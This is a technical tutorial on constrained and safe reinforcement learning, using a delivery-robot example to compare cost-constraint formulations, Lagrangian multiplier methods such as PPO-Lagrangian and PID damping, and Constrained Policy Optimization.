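An expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between the two robots. A chance constraint that allows a collision on at most 1% of trips excludes the first robot and accepts the second, which most people would consider more dangerous, because it limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold but not by how much. CVaR accounts for severity, but it separates the robots only if $\beta$ is small enough. Their average costs over the worst 2% of trips are still equal, and estimating the average over the worst 0.01% takes at least tens of thousands of trips.

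A limit on expected cost does limit catastrophes, but only loosely. If the average is at most 0.02, the probability of 200 or more collisions on a trip is at most $0.02/200$, or one in 10,000, so the second robot is as bad as the budget permits. Chance constraints are hard to handle directly, so some researchers instead limit the expected number of steps in unsafe states, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed that number, so keeping the number within a limit keeps the probability within it too, but this is sometimes too strict. An agent that enters an unsafe area in 1% of episodes and stays for 10 steps has an expected count of 0.1, so it would fail a limit of 0.02 even though 99% of its episodes are clean.

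A per-state constraint prevents an agent from offsetting recklessness in one state with caution in another. The delivery robot decides in a single state, so its per-state constraint is the same as a limit on expected cost. On a longer trip, the costs allowed at each step add up, so 100 steps with an expected cost of 0.02 each total 2. Wachi and colleagues also cover limits that vary from step to step, which suit rules such as a speed limit that changes along a road.

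Almost-sure and anytime constraints apply to every episode. They are equivalent if costs are never negative, because the running total is then highest at the end. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a car's fuel, where refueling is a negative cost. If a car with a 50-liter tank needs 60 liters to reach the next pump and would add 30 there, its final total is 60 − 30 = 30 liters. This is within the budget of 50, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the pump.

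### Keeping track of what remains

An agent that must stay within a nonzero budget on every episode has to remember how much of it has been used. Suppose the delivery robot can make up to two trips per shift and must never have more than one collision per shift. If it remembers its collisions, it can take the short route and go out again only if it has not had a collision, for an expected return of $10 + 0.95 \times 10 = 19.5$. If it cannot remember them, it can go out only once, for a return of 10, because any policy that might send it out twice could lead to two collisions. The gap grows with longer shifts. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that policies without this memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. It also proves that the same can happen when the budget of an expected-cost or chance constraint is tightened until no episode exceeds the real limit.

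Sootla and colleagues supply the memory by adding the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ allows for the lower weight of later costs, and with $\gamma = 1$ the agent simply subtracts each cost as it occurs. Provided costs are never negative, the episode stays within its budget exactly when $z$ never falls below zero. One limit on a sum has become a check at every step. The method enforces the check by changing the reward:

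$$\tilde r(s, z, a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

The result is an ordinary MDP on pairs $(s, z)$, and any standard algorithm can learn a policy for it. If $n$ were infinite and some policy could meet the constraint, the best policy would meet it with probability one.

In practice $n$ is finite, so it has to be large enough to keep the robot within its budget. After one collision, the robot on its second trip can earn 0 in the depot, $10 - 0.05n$ on the short route or $6 - 0.01n$ on the long one. It stays in the depot only if $n$ exceeds 600. In theory, raising $n$ doesn't make the robot overcautious, as raising an ordinary collision penalty can, because $n$ never applies within the budget. But when Sootla and colleagues trained agents on a simulated double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually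 high costs, while values of 10,000 and above produced more of them, probably for numerical reasons.

On a simpler pendulum task, three standard algorithms with the added state kept every test episode within the budget, and established constrained methods did not. Each method had five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. Even if all 500 episodes had come from a single policy without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 0.6%, so the results are better evidence that violations are rare than that they never happen. In Safety Gym, a few episodes exceeded the budget, and average task performance was lower than with the established methods.

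In the double pendulum task, where only the starting position was random, agents under an expected-cost constraint acted aggressively from some positions and cautiously from others. Their average cost was within budget, but the cost from some positions was far above it. When Sootla and colleagues kept the changed reward but removed $z$ from the state, the agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse, as a robot without memory would.

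Their method doesn't prevent violations during training, and each further constraint would add another variable to the state. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the starting budget on a schedule can reduce violations while the agent learns. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the remaining budget more strictly, by removing every action that has any chance of exceeding it. After one collision, the robot could choose only the depot. This approach requires knowing every cost an action could incur.

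### The price in computation

Linear programming efficiently solves problems with expected-cost constraints if the policy may randomize. Solving problems with chance, almost-sure or anytime constraints is NP-hard. Anytime constraints are hard because they can encode the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. If the agent decides at each step whether to take one item, with the item's value as the reward, its weight as the cost and the bag's weight limit as the budget, the best policy gives the best way to pack the bag. With two or more such constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

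For more than a decade, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for chance constraints, even an approximate one. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gave an approximate algorithm that also covers expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints and mixtures of them. The policy it finds collects at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds the budget by at most a chosen margin $\epsilon$. For a chance constraint, the probability of violation may also exceed its limit by up to $\epsilon$.

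The algorithm hands out the budget in advance. For an expected-cost constraint, an agent with budget $b$ in state $s$ picks an action and also a budget $b_{s'}$ for each state that might come next, subject to

$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b_{s'} \le b .$$

A robot with 0.02 of its budget left, at a junction that leads to a busy or an empty street with equal probability, could allot 0.04 to the busy street and 0 to the empty one. There are too many possible allotments to try them all, so the algorithm chooses the amount for one state at a time and rounds the running totals.

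A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With one constraint, McMahan's bound on the running time grows as the sixth power of the number of states and the seventh power of the episode length, so doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 64. Each further constraint raises these exponents, and if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of feasible is NP-hard.

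Indicator costs avoid much of the difficulty. Knapsack problems are hard because the weights can add up to a huge number of different totals, whereas a count of collisions over 100 steps has only 101 possible values, so an agent can track it exactly. If the almost-sure limit on collisions is a whole number, allowing a margin $\epsilon$ below 1 doesn't loosen it, because a whole number that is at most 1.5 is at most 1.

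### Limiting only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires's 2026 method builds on utility constraints, which limit the average of some chosen function of the total cost. Their choice is the excess over a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(C - b,\, 0)] \le 0$$

Low-cost episodes can no longer offset high-cost ones, because a cost below $b$ counts the same as a cost of exactly $b$. With $b = 1$, the robot with one collision on 2% of trips has no excess, and the robot with 200 collisions on one trip in 10,000 has an expected excess of $199/10{,}000 = 0.0199$. Taken literally, the formula is an almost-sure constraint, because a nonnegative excess can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. During training, however, the method allows a small positive excess.

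They tested it on a driving task with a budget of 25, using variants of the same agent.

| Constraint and training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average cost, one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess, many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess, one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

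All four agents meet the standard constraint, but two of them exceed the budget in about a third of episodes. Among agents trained on many budgets, limiting the excess cuts that share by about three quarters and lowers the return by 2%. When each agent trains for a single budget, limiting the excess almost eliminates violations but lowers the return by 18%.

Wachi and colleagues expect stricter constraints to reduce reward. This must be true of the best possible policies, because tightening a constraint only removes options. But trained agents are seldom optimal, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires note that stricter constraints have repeatedly improved scores on benchmarks that measure only average cost. On all 16 navigation tasks, their agent had higher returns than the established methods they compared it with. They offer no theoretical guarantee for it, and an agent that goes over budget in 0.7%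 of episodes is still unsuitable where one such episode would be a disaster.

### Outcomes that must never happen

If an outcome must never happen, the constraint should be almost-sure, with an indicator cost and a budget of zero. Because the cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if it is zero with probability one, so the expected-cost and almost-sure constraints are equivalent at this budget. The agent also does not need to track a remaining budget.

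Every state the agent can reach must offer an action that has no chance of causing the outcome or of leading to a state without such an action. Someone must also know which actions these are before the agent acts, because an agent that learns from its first failure has already broken the constraint.

The delivery robot can meet this standard only by staying in the depot. For it to deliver parcels as well, the designer has to change the street or the rule. A fenced lane might make collisions with pedestrians impossible. A mechanical speed limiter would still allow collisions, but it could prevent those in which the robot is moving faster than walking pace, and a zero budget for those would be feasible.

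## Training with an adjustable penalty

A delivery robot that doesn't know its routes' collision probabilities can still search for the penalty that makes the routes equally good, which is 100 per collision. It starts with a low penalty, counts its collisions, and raises the penalty if they exceed the budget or lowers it if they don't. Researchers call this a Lagrangian or primal-dual method, and the penalty is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$.

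### What happens with a fixed penalty

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested the simpler approach of choosing one penalty in advance. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a large circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. They trained it with penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. With a coefficient of 1, the robot maximized its reward but incurred very high costs, and with 5 it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

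The delivery robot's behavior is just as sensitive to the penalty near its critical value of 100. A second difficulty in Ant-Circle may be that a robot that cannot yet run encounters the penalty before the reward and learns to stay still. Only three coefficients were tested, so a value between 1 and 5 might have worked, but a designer would have had to find it.

A multiplier that works in one task may also be useless in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1000, in five simulated tasks. The largest multiplier that left the agent with more than 75% of its unpenalized return was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

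### The Lagrangian and its dual

The Lagrangian combines the return and the constraint in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Suppose an opponent sees the agent's policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J(\pi)$. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ forever and push $L$ toward minus infinity. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy:

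$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda) = \text{the best feasible return}.$$

The dual problem reverses the order. The opponent commits to a price first, and the agent responds with the policy that maximizes $L$ at that price. The agent's part is now ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so existing algorithms can do it. Because the agent moves second, it always does at least as well as in the original problem. For the delivery robot, the best value at each price is

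$$D(\lambda) = \max\,(10 - 0.03\lambda,\; 6 + 0.01\lambda),$$

where the first term is the short route and the second is the long one. $D$ falls from 10 at $\lambda = 0$ to 7 at $\lambda = 100$ and then rises. Its lowest value, 7, equals the best feasible return, so the difference between the two problems, called the duality gap, is zero. If the robot had to use one route forever, its best feasible return would be 6 while the dual value stayed at 7, and the gap would be 1.

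In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded, the agent can use any policy, including random ones, and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. This last requirement is called Slater's condition. The robot's long route meets it, with a cost of 0.01 against a budget of 0.02. They prove the result by examining how the best return changes with the budget. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, so the best return at a budget in between is at least the corresponding average of the other two. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition rules out a gap.

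A neural network cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the resulting loss is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where the constant grows with the multipliers. They acknowledge that commonly used networks may not meet this condition, because most output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. For example, a steering policy of this kind centers its choices on a single angle, so it cannot pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time without also sometimes steering at it.

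The result also requires a single fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of a duality gap when the policy must handle a range of possible probabilities.

A zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but it doesn't ensure that a policy maximizing $L$ is feasible. In the robot example at $\lambda = 100$, infeasible policies maximize $L$ just as well as the optimal one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use their two-region example to refute the conclusion that only the multipliers remain to be found. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) make the same mistake in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, where they cite the zero gap as a guarantee that training converges to the optimal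 policy with unlimited data, which the theorem doesn't prove.

### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

Finding the best policy at every price would take a full training run each time. Practical methods instead make one small policy update and then adjust $\lambda$. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard example, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It repeats five steps:

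1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording the reward and cost of every step, and average the episodes' total costs to get an estimate $\hat J_c$.
2. Fit two value networks to the data, one for future reward and one for future cost, and use them to estimate the reward advantage $A_r$ and cost advantage $A_c$ of each action taken.
3. Combine the two advantages at the current price: $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1 + \lambda)$.
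4. Make actions with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. PPO removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update.
5. Adjust the price with a step size $\eta$: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\bigr)$.

Some earlier methods trained one value network on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use two networks, one for reward and one for cost, because $\lambda$ may change quickly. As Girstl and colleagues explain, a single network has to relearn all its estimates after a large change in $\lambda$, which is slow. With two networks, a new value of $\lambda$ takes effect immediately in step 3.

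Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ leaves the best policy unchanged and keeps a large $\lambda$ from causing a huge, destabilizing update, but training still depends on the units of reward and cost. If the delivery robot's rewards were 1,000 and 600 instead of 10 and 6, the routes would tie at $\lambda = 10{,}000$, and a step size that reached the old value in four updates would need more than 300 to reach the new one. Stooke and colleagues therefore also rescale the cost's contribution by the ratio of the reward gradient to the cost gradient. In a navigation task, this made learning nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

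The designer must still choose the starting value of the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the step size for updating it. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a software library's documentation page, shows a starting value of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035 for a cost limit of 25. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, from another library, warns that large values of either setting can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to violations. Both settings are hard to choose, as a fixed penalty is, but an error in them is less serious because $\lambda$ keeps adjusting.

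### A price that never settles

Suppose the delivery robot updates the multiplier $\lambda$ with a step size of 1000, using its exact expected cost, and fully relearns its best route after each change in $\lambda$. If the routes tie, it takes the long one. On the short route its expected cost is 0.03 over budget, so each update raises $\lambda$ by 30. On the long route its expected cost is 0.01 under budget, so each update lowers $\lambda$ by 10.

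| Update | $\lambda$ | Best route at this price | Expected cost | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 0.05 | +30 |
| 2 | 30 | Short | 0.05 | +30 |
| 3 | 60 | Short | 0.05 | +30 |
| 4 | 90 | Short | 0.05 | +30 |
| 5 | 120 | Long | 0.01 | −10 |
| 6 | 110 | Long | 0.01 | −10 |
| 7 | 100 | Long (tie) | 0.01 | −10 |
| 8 | 90 | Short | 0.05 | +30 |

From update 4 onward, the penalty cycles through 90, 120, 110 and 100 forever. The robot takes the short route in one update out of four, so over a cycle its average return is 7 and its average cost is 0.02, exactly the optimum. But no single policy in the cycle is optimal, because one exceeds the cost budget and the others each have a return 1 below the optimum.

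A smaller step doesn't stop this. With a step of 100, $\lambda$ eventually stays between 99 and 102, but the robot still switches completely from one route to the other. $\lambda$ also takes 33 updates to reach the cycle instead of three, and the robot takes the short route and exceeds the budget throughout those updates.

The average comes out right because $\lambda$ keeps a running total of the excess cost. Adding up the first $K$ updates gives

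$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta K} .$$

If $\lambda$ stays bounded, the average excess must shrink toward zero. After 100 updates the robot's $\lambda$ is 120, so its average cost has been $0.02 + 120/100{,}000 = 0.0212$.

This is an average-iterate guarantee, which covers all the policies from a training run taken together. To benefit from it, an operator would have to save the policies and draw one at random for each trip. Most operators deploy only the last policy, so they need a last-iterate guarantee. If the robot's training stopped at a random point in the cycle, the operator would have a one-in-four chance of deploying a policy that always takes the short route.

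Paternain and colleagues prove that the dual value $D(\lambda)$ comes within a margin of the best feasible return, and that this margin grows with the step size and with any error in training the policy. In the robot example, $D$ stays between 7 and 7.3 throughout the cycle, close to the true value of 7, even though training keeps switching between two wrong policies.

The method was tested on a grid where the shortest path to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When the best path was computed exactly for each penalty value, the measured gap effectively vanished. With one policy update per penalty change, as in PPO-Lagrangian, the gap shrank more slowly and was expected to get only near zero. The agent ended up using the safe bridge. This task is easier than the robot's because always taking the safe bridge is acceptable, so the agent doesn't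 have to hold a precise mixture.

Sampling adds noise to this process. A robot that always takes the long route has three or more collisions in about 8% of batches of 100 trips. In those batches, its measured cost is at least 0.03, so $\lambda$ increases even though the policy is well within budget.

### Which variable should move faster?

Proofs about these methods usually assume that the policy learns much faster than $\lambda$ changes, so that $\lambda$ is nearly constant while the policy adapts. Szepesvári objects to this in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Given enough time at one value of $\lambda$, the policy reaches the best response to that value, which is generally an extreme such as always taking one route. He argues that $\lambda$ should change faster than the policy.

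The delivery robot shows how his proposal works. Suppose $\lambda$ can be at most 200 and reacts at once. Whenever the short route's share is above 25%, $\lambda$ jumps to 200, the route's net advantage becomes $4 - 0.04 \times 200 = -4$, and its share falls. Whenever the share is below 25%, $\lambda$ drops to 0, the advantage becomes 4, and the share rises. If the policy's steps gradually shrink, the share settles at 25%, while $\lambda$ now jumps between 0 and 200. In effect, the robot receives a penalty of 200 times its excess cost, which is the penalty on the excess that singles out the optimum for any coefficient above 100.

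Szepesvári simulated a similar problem with one state, two actions and no noise. With step sizes of $1/k$ for the slow variable and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the fast one, only the slow variable converged, whether that was the policy or the penalty. His choice to update the policy slowly makes sense, since operators deploy the policy. But he calls the remaining oscillations and slow convergence worrisome even in such a simple example, and says he has not seen a complete analysis.

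In experiments with neural networks, Stooke and colleagues found that raising the multiplier's step size made the cost oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, as Szepesvári would expect. It also lowered the return. With a very large step, noise in the cost estimates made $\lambda$ swing between extremes, so the agent made little progress on its task.

### Damping the oscillation

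In practice the policy neither stands still nor fully relearns between price changes, so it tends to swing back and forth. Let $u$ be the amount by which the robot's short-route share exceeds 25%, and suppose the share grows at a rate $\alpha$ times the short route's net advantage, $4 - 0.04\lambda$. The excess cost is $0.04u$. Treating the updates as continuous in time, with $\eta$ as the multiplier's rate, gives

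$$\ddot u + 0.0016\,\alpha\eta\, u = 0,$$

the equation of a pendulum without friction. The price keeps rising for as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks only when the share has come back down to 25%. By then the price is too high, and the share falls too far. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier in a training run with a simulated four-legged robot.

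They recognized the standard update as integral control, in which a controller reacts only to the running total of past errors. Engineers commonly add two further terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess cost, $I$ is its running total, kept at or above zero, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell. The proportional term raises the price as soon as the cost is too high and removes that part of the price as soon as the cost comes down. In the robot's equation it supplies the missing friction:

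$$\ddot u + 0.0016\,\alpha K_P\, \dot u + 0.0016\,\alpha\eta\, u = 0 .$$

The derivative term can raise the price while the cost is still within budget but climbing.

Stooke and colleagues found oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks with the standard update. In the four tasks where they measured total excess cost over training, the proportional term reduced it across a wide range of integral settings, while returns stayed relatively high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

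Sootla and colleagues, however, saw no significant difference between PID control and a standard Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals, 1% of episodes had costs above 83 with PID control and above 64 with the standard method. The two studies may not conflict, because PID control steadies the average cost from one update to the next, while Sootla and colleagues looked at how widely costs vary between episodes, which the controller does not target.

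Another way to add damping is an augmented Lagrangian, which also subtracts $\frac{\kappa}{2}$ times the square of the excess cost. Near the optimum, this acts like adding $\kappa$ times the current excess to $\lambda$, so for a robot whose policy changes gradually it works the same as a proportional term. It also helps a robot that fully relearns its policy at each value of $\lambda$. PID control cannot help that robot, because the robot's best response is still a single route. With $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0$, the robot's best policy under the augmented Lagrangian takes the short route on 50% of trips, for an excess cost of 0.01. Raising $\lambda$ by $\kappa$ times that excess brings it to 100, and the best policy then takes the short route on 25% of trips, which is optimal.

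Recent papers build on both ideas. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the multiplier often oscillates in methods that learn from stored experience, and adds the quadratic term to counter this. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term to steady a network that learns a separate multiplier for each state. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but tests it only in simulation. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) notes that evidence on how well automatic multiplier updates work is still limited.

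### Getting the last policy to converge

Another remedy makes the best response to a price change smoothly instead of all at once. A common way is to add a small bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the agent's choices. With a bonus of weight $w$, the robot's best short-route share at price $\lambda$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 0.04\lambda)/w}} .$$

With $w = 1$, the share is 25% when $\lambda$ is about 127.5. If the robot starts at $\lambda = 0$ with the same multiplier step of 1000, $\lambda$ rises to that value and stays there, and the last policy is optimal. With $w$ below 0.15, the share changes too abruptly with $\lambda$ for this step size, and $\lambda$ cycles again. In problems with more states, the bonus also makes the agent act randomly where randomness doesn't help.

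*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of last-iterate convergence from 2023 and 2024 and adds a method that recomputes $\lambda$ from each batch of episodes. The method adds the batch's mean cost to a second average cost that gives more weight to episodes with high penalized returns, then subtracts the budget and uses the result to set $\lambda$. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start once that cost passed half the budget.

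They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian on two simulated running tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five runs of each method.

| Task | Method | Updates over budget | Mean change in $\lambda$ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 0.0075 |
| Ant | New method | 6.7% | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d | New method | 13.0% | 0.1154 |

Final returns on Ant were nearly equal. The multiplier $\lambda$ varied about ten times as much under the safer method, so a steady $\lambda$ does not by itself indicate safety. Much of the improvement seems to come from penalizing cost early. On Ant, a simpler variant that began penalizing only when cost reached the full budget exceeded the budget in 52.9% of updates, compared with 24.8% for one that began at half the budget.

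Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy itself converges, but only if the problem is small enough to list every state, there is an entropy bonus, and $\lambda$ responds weakly enough. But their bound on the remaining violation grows as that response weakens. The policy converges exactly to the best one for the problem with the bonus if a parameter matches the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows in advance.

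In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) aim to move the policy gradually toward the feasible set. At each stage they solve a simplified problem whose solution is guaranteed to be closer to that set, then train a neural network to copy the solution. They report more stable learning early in training, when the policy has no information about where the limits lie, and performance comparable to or better than that of highly tuned methods. The guarantee does not cover how much reward the policy earns within the feasible set.

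### Reading a training log

Plots of cost, return and $\lambda$ over the course of training reveal many of these problems.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ falls to zero and cost stays below the budget | The budget does not restrict the agent |
| $\lambda$ climbs without end and cost levels off above the budget | No policy the agent can learn meets the budget |
| $\lambda$ climbs slowly and cost is only starting to fall | The multiplier step is too small for the scale of the reward |
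| Cost and $\lambda$ both swing, with $\lambda$ peaking a quarter of a cycle later | Integral control without damping |
| $\lambda$ jumps between extremes and return drops | The multiplier step is too large or the cost estimate too noisy |
| $\lambda$ is high from the start, cost is near zero and return is flat | The starting price is too high, and the agent has learned to do nothing |
| Cost jumps after a long quiet period | The agent has learned a new skill, and the old price is too low for it |

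*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on automated driving, has a table that matches the first two patterns, in which a multiplier of zero means the constraint has no effect and an infinite one means it cannot be met. With a budget of 0.005, for example, the delivery robot would end up on the long route and $\lambda$ would still rise by 5 at every update. Training an agent only to minimize cost gives an estimate of the lowest budget it can meet.

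Achiam and colleagues saw the last pattern in Ant-Circle. Their Lagrangian agent stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked before $\lambda$ could rise enough to control it. Starting with a high $\lambda$ is not a reliable way to prevent this, because $\lambda$ may have fallen by the time the agent learns the skill. In simpler tasks, a starting value of 1000 kept the agent within its limit but could substantially reduce its return.

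When the cost limit is zero, the standard update can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it, because costs are never negative and so the measured excess isn't either. One unlucky batch early in training therefore permanently raises the penalty. This may partly explain why Lagrangian methods trained unstably and failed to reach a reasonable reward with a cost limit of zero in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023).

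Smoothed plots can hide an oscillation completely. A moving average over four updates would show the delivery robot's cost as a flat line at 0.02, exactly on budget. Testing only the last saved policy would reveal the problem. The budget allows 20 collisions in a thousand trips, but that policy would cause about 50 or about 10, depending on where training stopped.

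## Limiting each policy update

A policy that meets its cost limit can exceed that limit after a single update, even if the agent has measured the policy's costs perfectly. The measurements come from the states that the old policy visits, and the new policy may visit different ones. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep each update small enough that the old measurements remain reasonably accurate for the new policy.

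### Why a large update can break the budget

Suppose the delivery robot now decides on each trip whether to cut through an alley and, once inside, whether to drive fast. It collides with probability 0.2 if it drives fast in the alley and never collides otherwise. It currently enters the alley on 10% of trips and drives fast on 10% of those, so its expected cost is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.002$, a tenth of the 0.02 budget.

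From this behavior, the robot estimates that entering the alley adds 0.02 to the expected cost of a trip, because it drives fast there only 10% of the time. It also estimates that driving fast adds 0.02, because it is in the alley on only 10% of trips. If it enters with probability $p$ and then drives fast with probability $q$, the expected cost calculated from its cost advantages is $0.02p + 0.02q - 0.002$, whereas the true value is $0.2pq$.

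| Enters the alley | Drives fast there | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.004 | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.018 | 0.05 |

The last policy's predicted cost is within budget, but its true cost is 2.5 times the budget. The prediction error is 0.2 times the product of the two changes, so it is close to zero when the changes are small.

### A bound on the change in cost

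An exact formula relates the costs of a current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$. The agent doesn't know these shares until it runs the new policy. CPO therefore uses the old policy's shares, $d^\pi$, which gives an estimate called the surrogate. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far the surrogate can understate the change:

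$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right] + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(s)\right]$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}(s)$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$. The number $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice, once because costs add up over many steps and once because a single changed action can alter every state that follows.

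CPO measures the distance between policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one state is

$$D_{KL}(s) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} .$$

By Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV}$ is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so limiting the average KL divergence limits the last term of the bound.

An update that included this error term in the constraint would never exceed the budget, provided it started from a feasible policy. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the term is so large that the policy would hardly move. CPO leaves the term out and limits the KL divergence instead:

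$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \bar A(\pi)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\bar A_C(\pi)}{1-\gamma} \le d,\\
& \bar D_{KL}(\pi) \le \delta .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\bar A$ and $\bar A_C$ are the new policy's average reward and cost advantages, and $\bar D_{KL}$ is the new policy's average KL divergence from $\pi_k$. All three averages are over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. The policies that satisfy the last line form the trust region. CPO takes this region from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method for problems without constraints, and adds the cost constraint.

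### Computing the update

A neural network has too many parameters to solve this problem directly. CPO replaces the reward and cost by straight-line approximations and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. If $\Delta$ is the change in the network's parameters, the problem becomes

$$\text{maximize } g^T\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^T\Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^T H \Delta \le \delta ,$$

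where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the parameters. The dual problem has only one variable per constraint. With a price $\lambda$ on cost and a second price $\omega$ on distance, the solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\omega} H^{-1}(g - \lambda b), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^T H^{-1} b + \omega c}{b^T H^{-1} b}\right).$$

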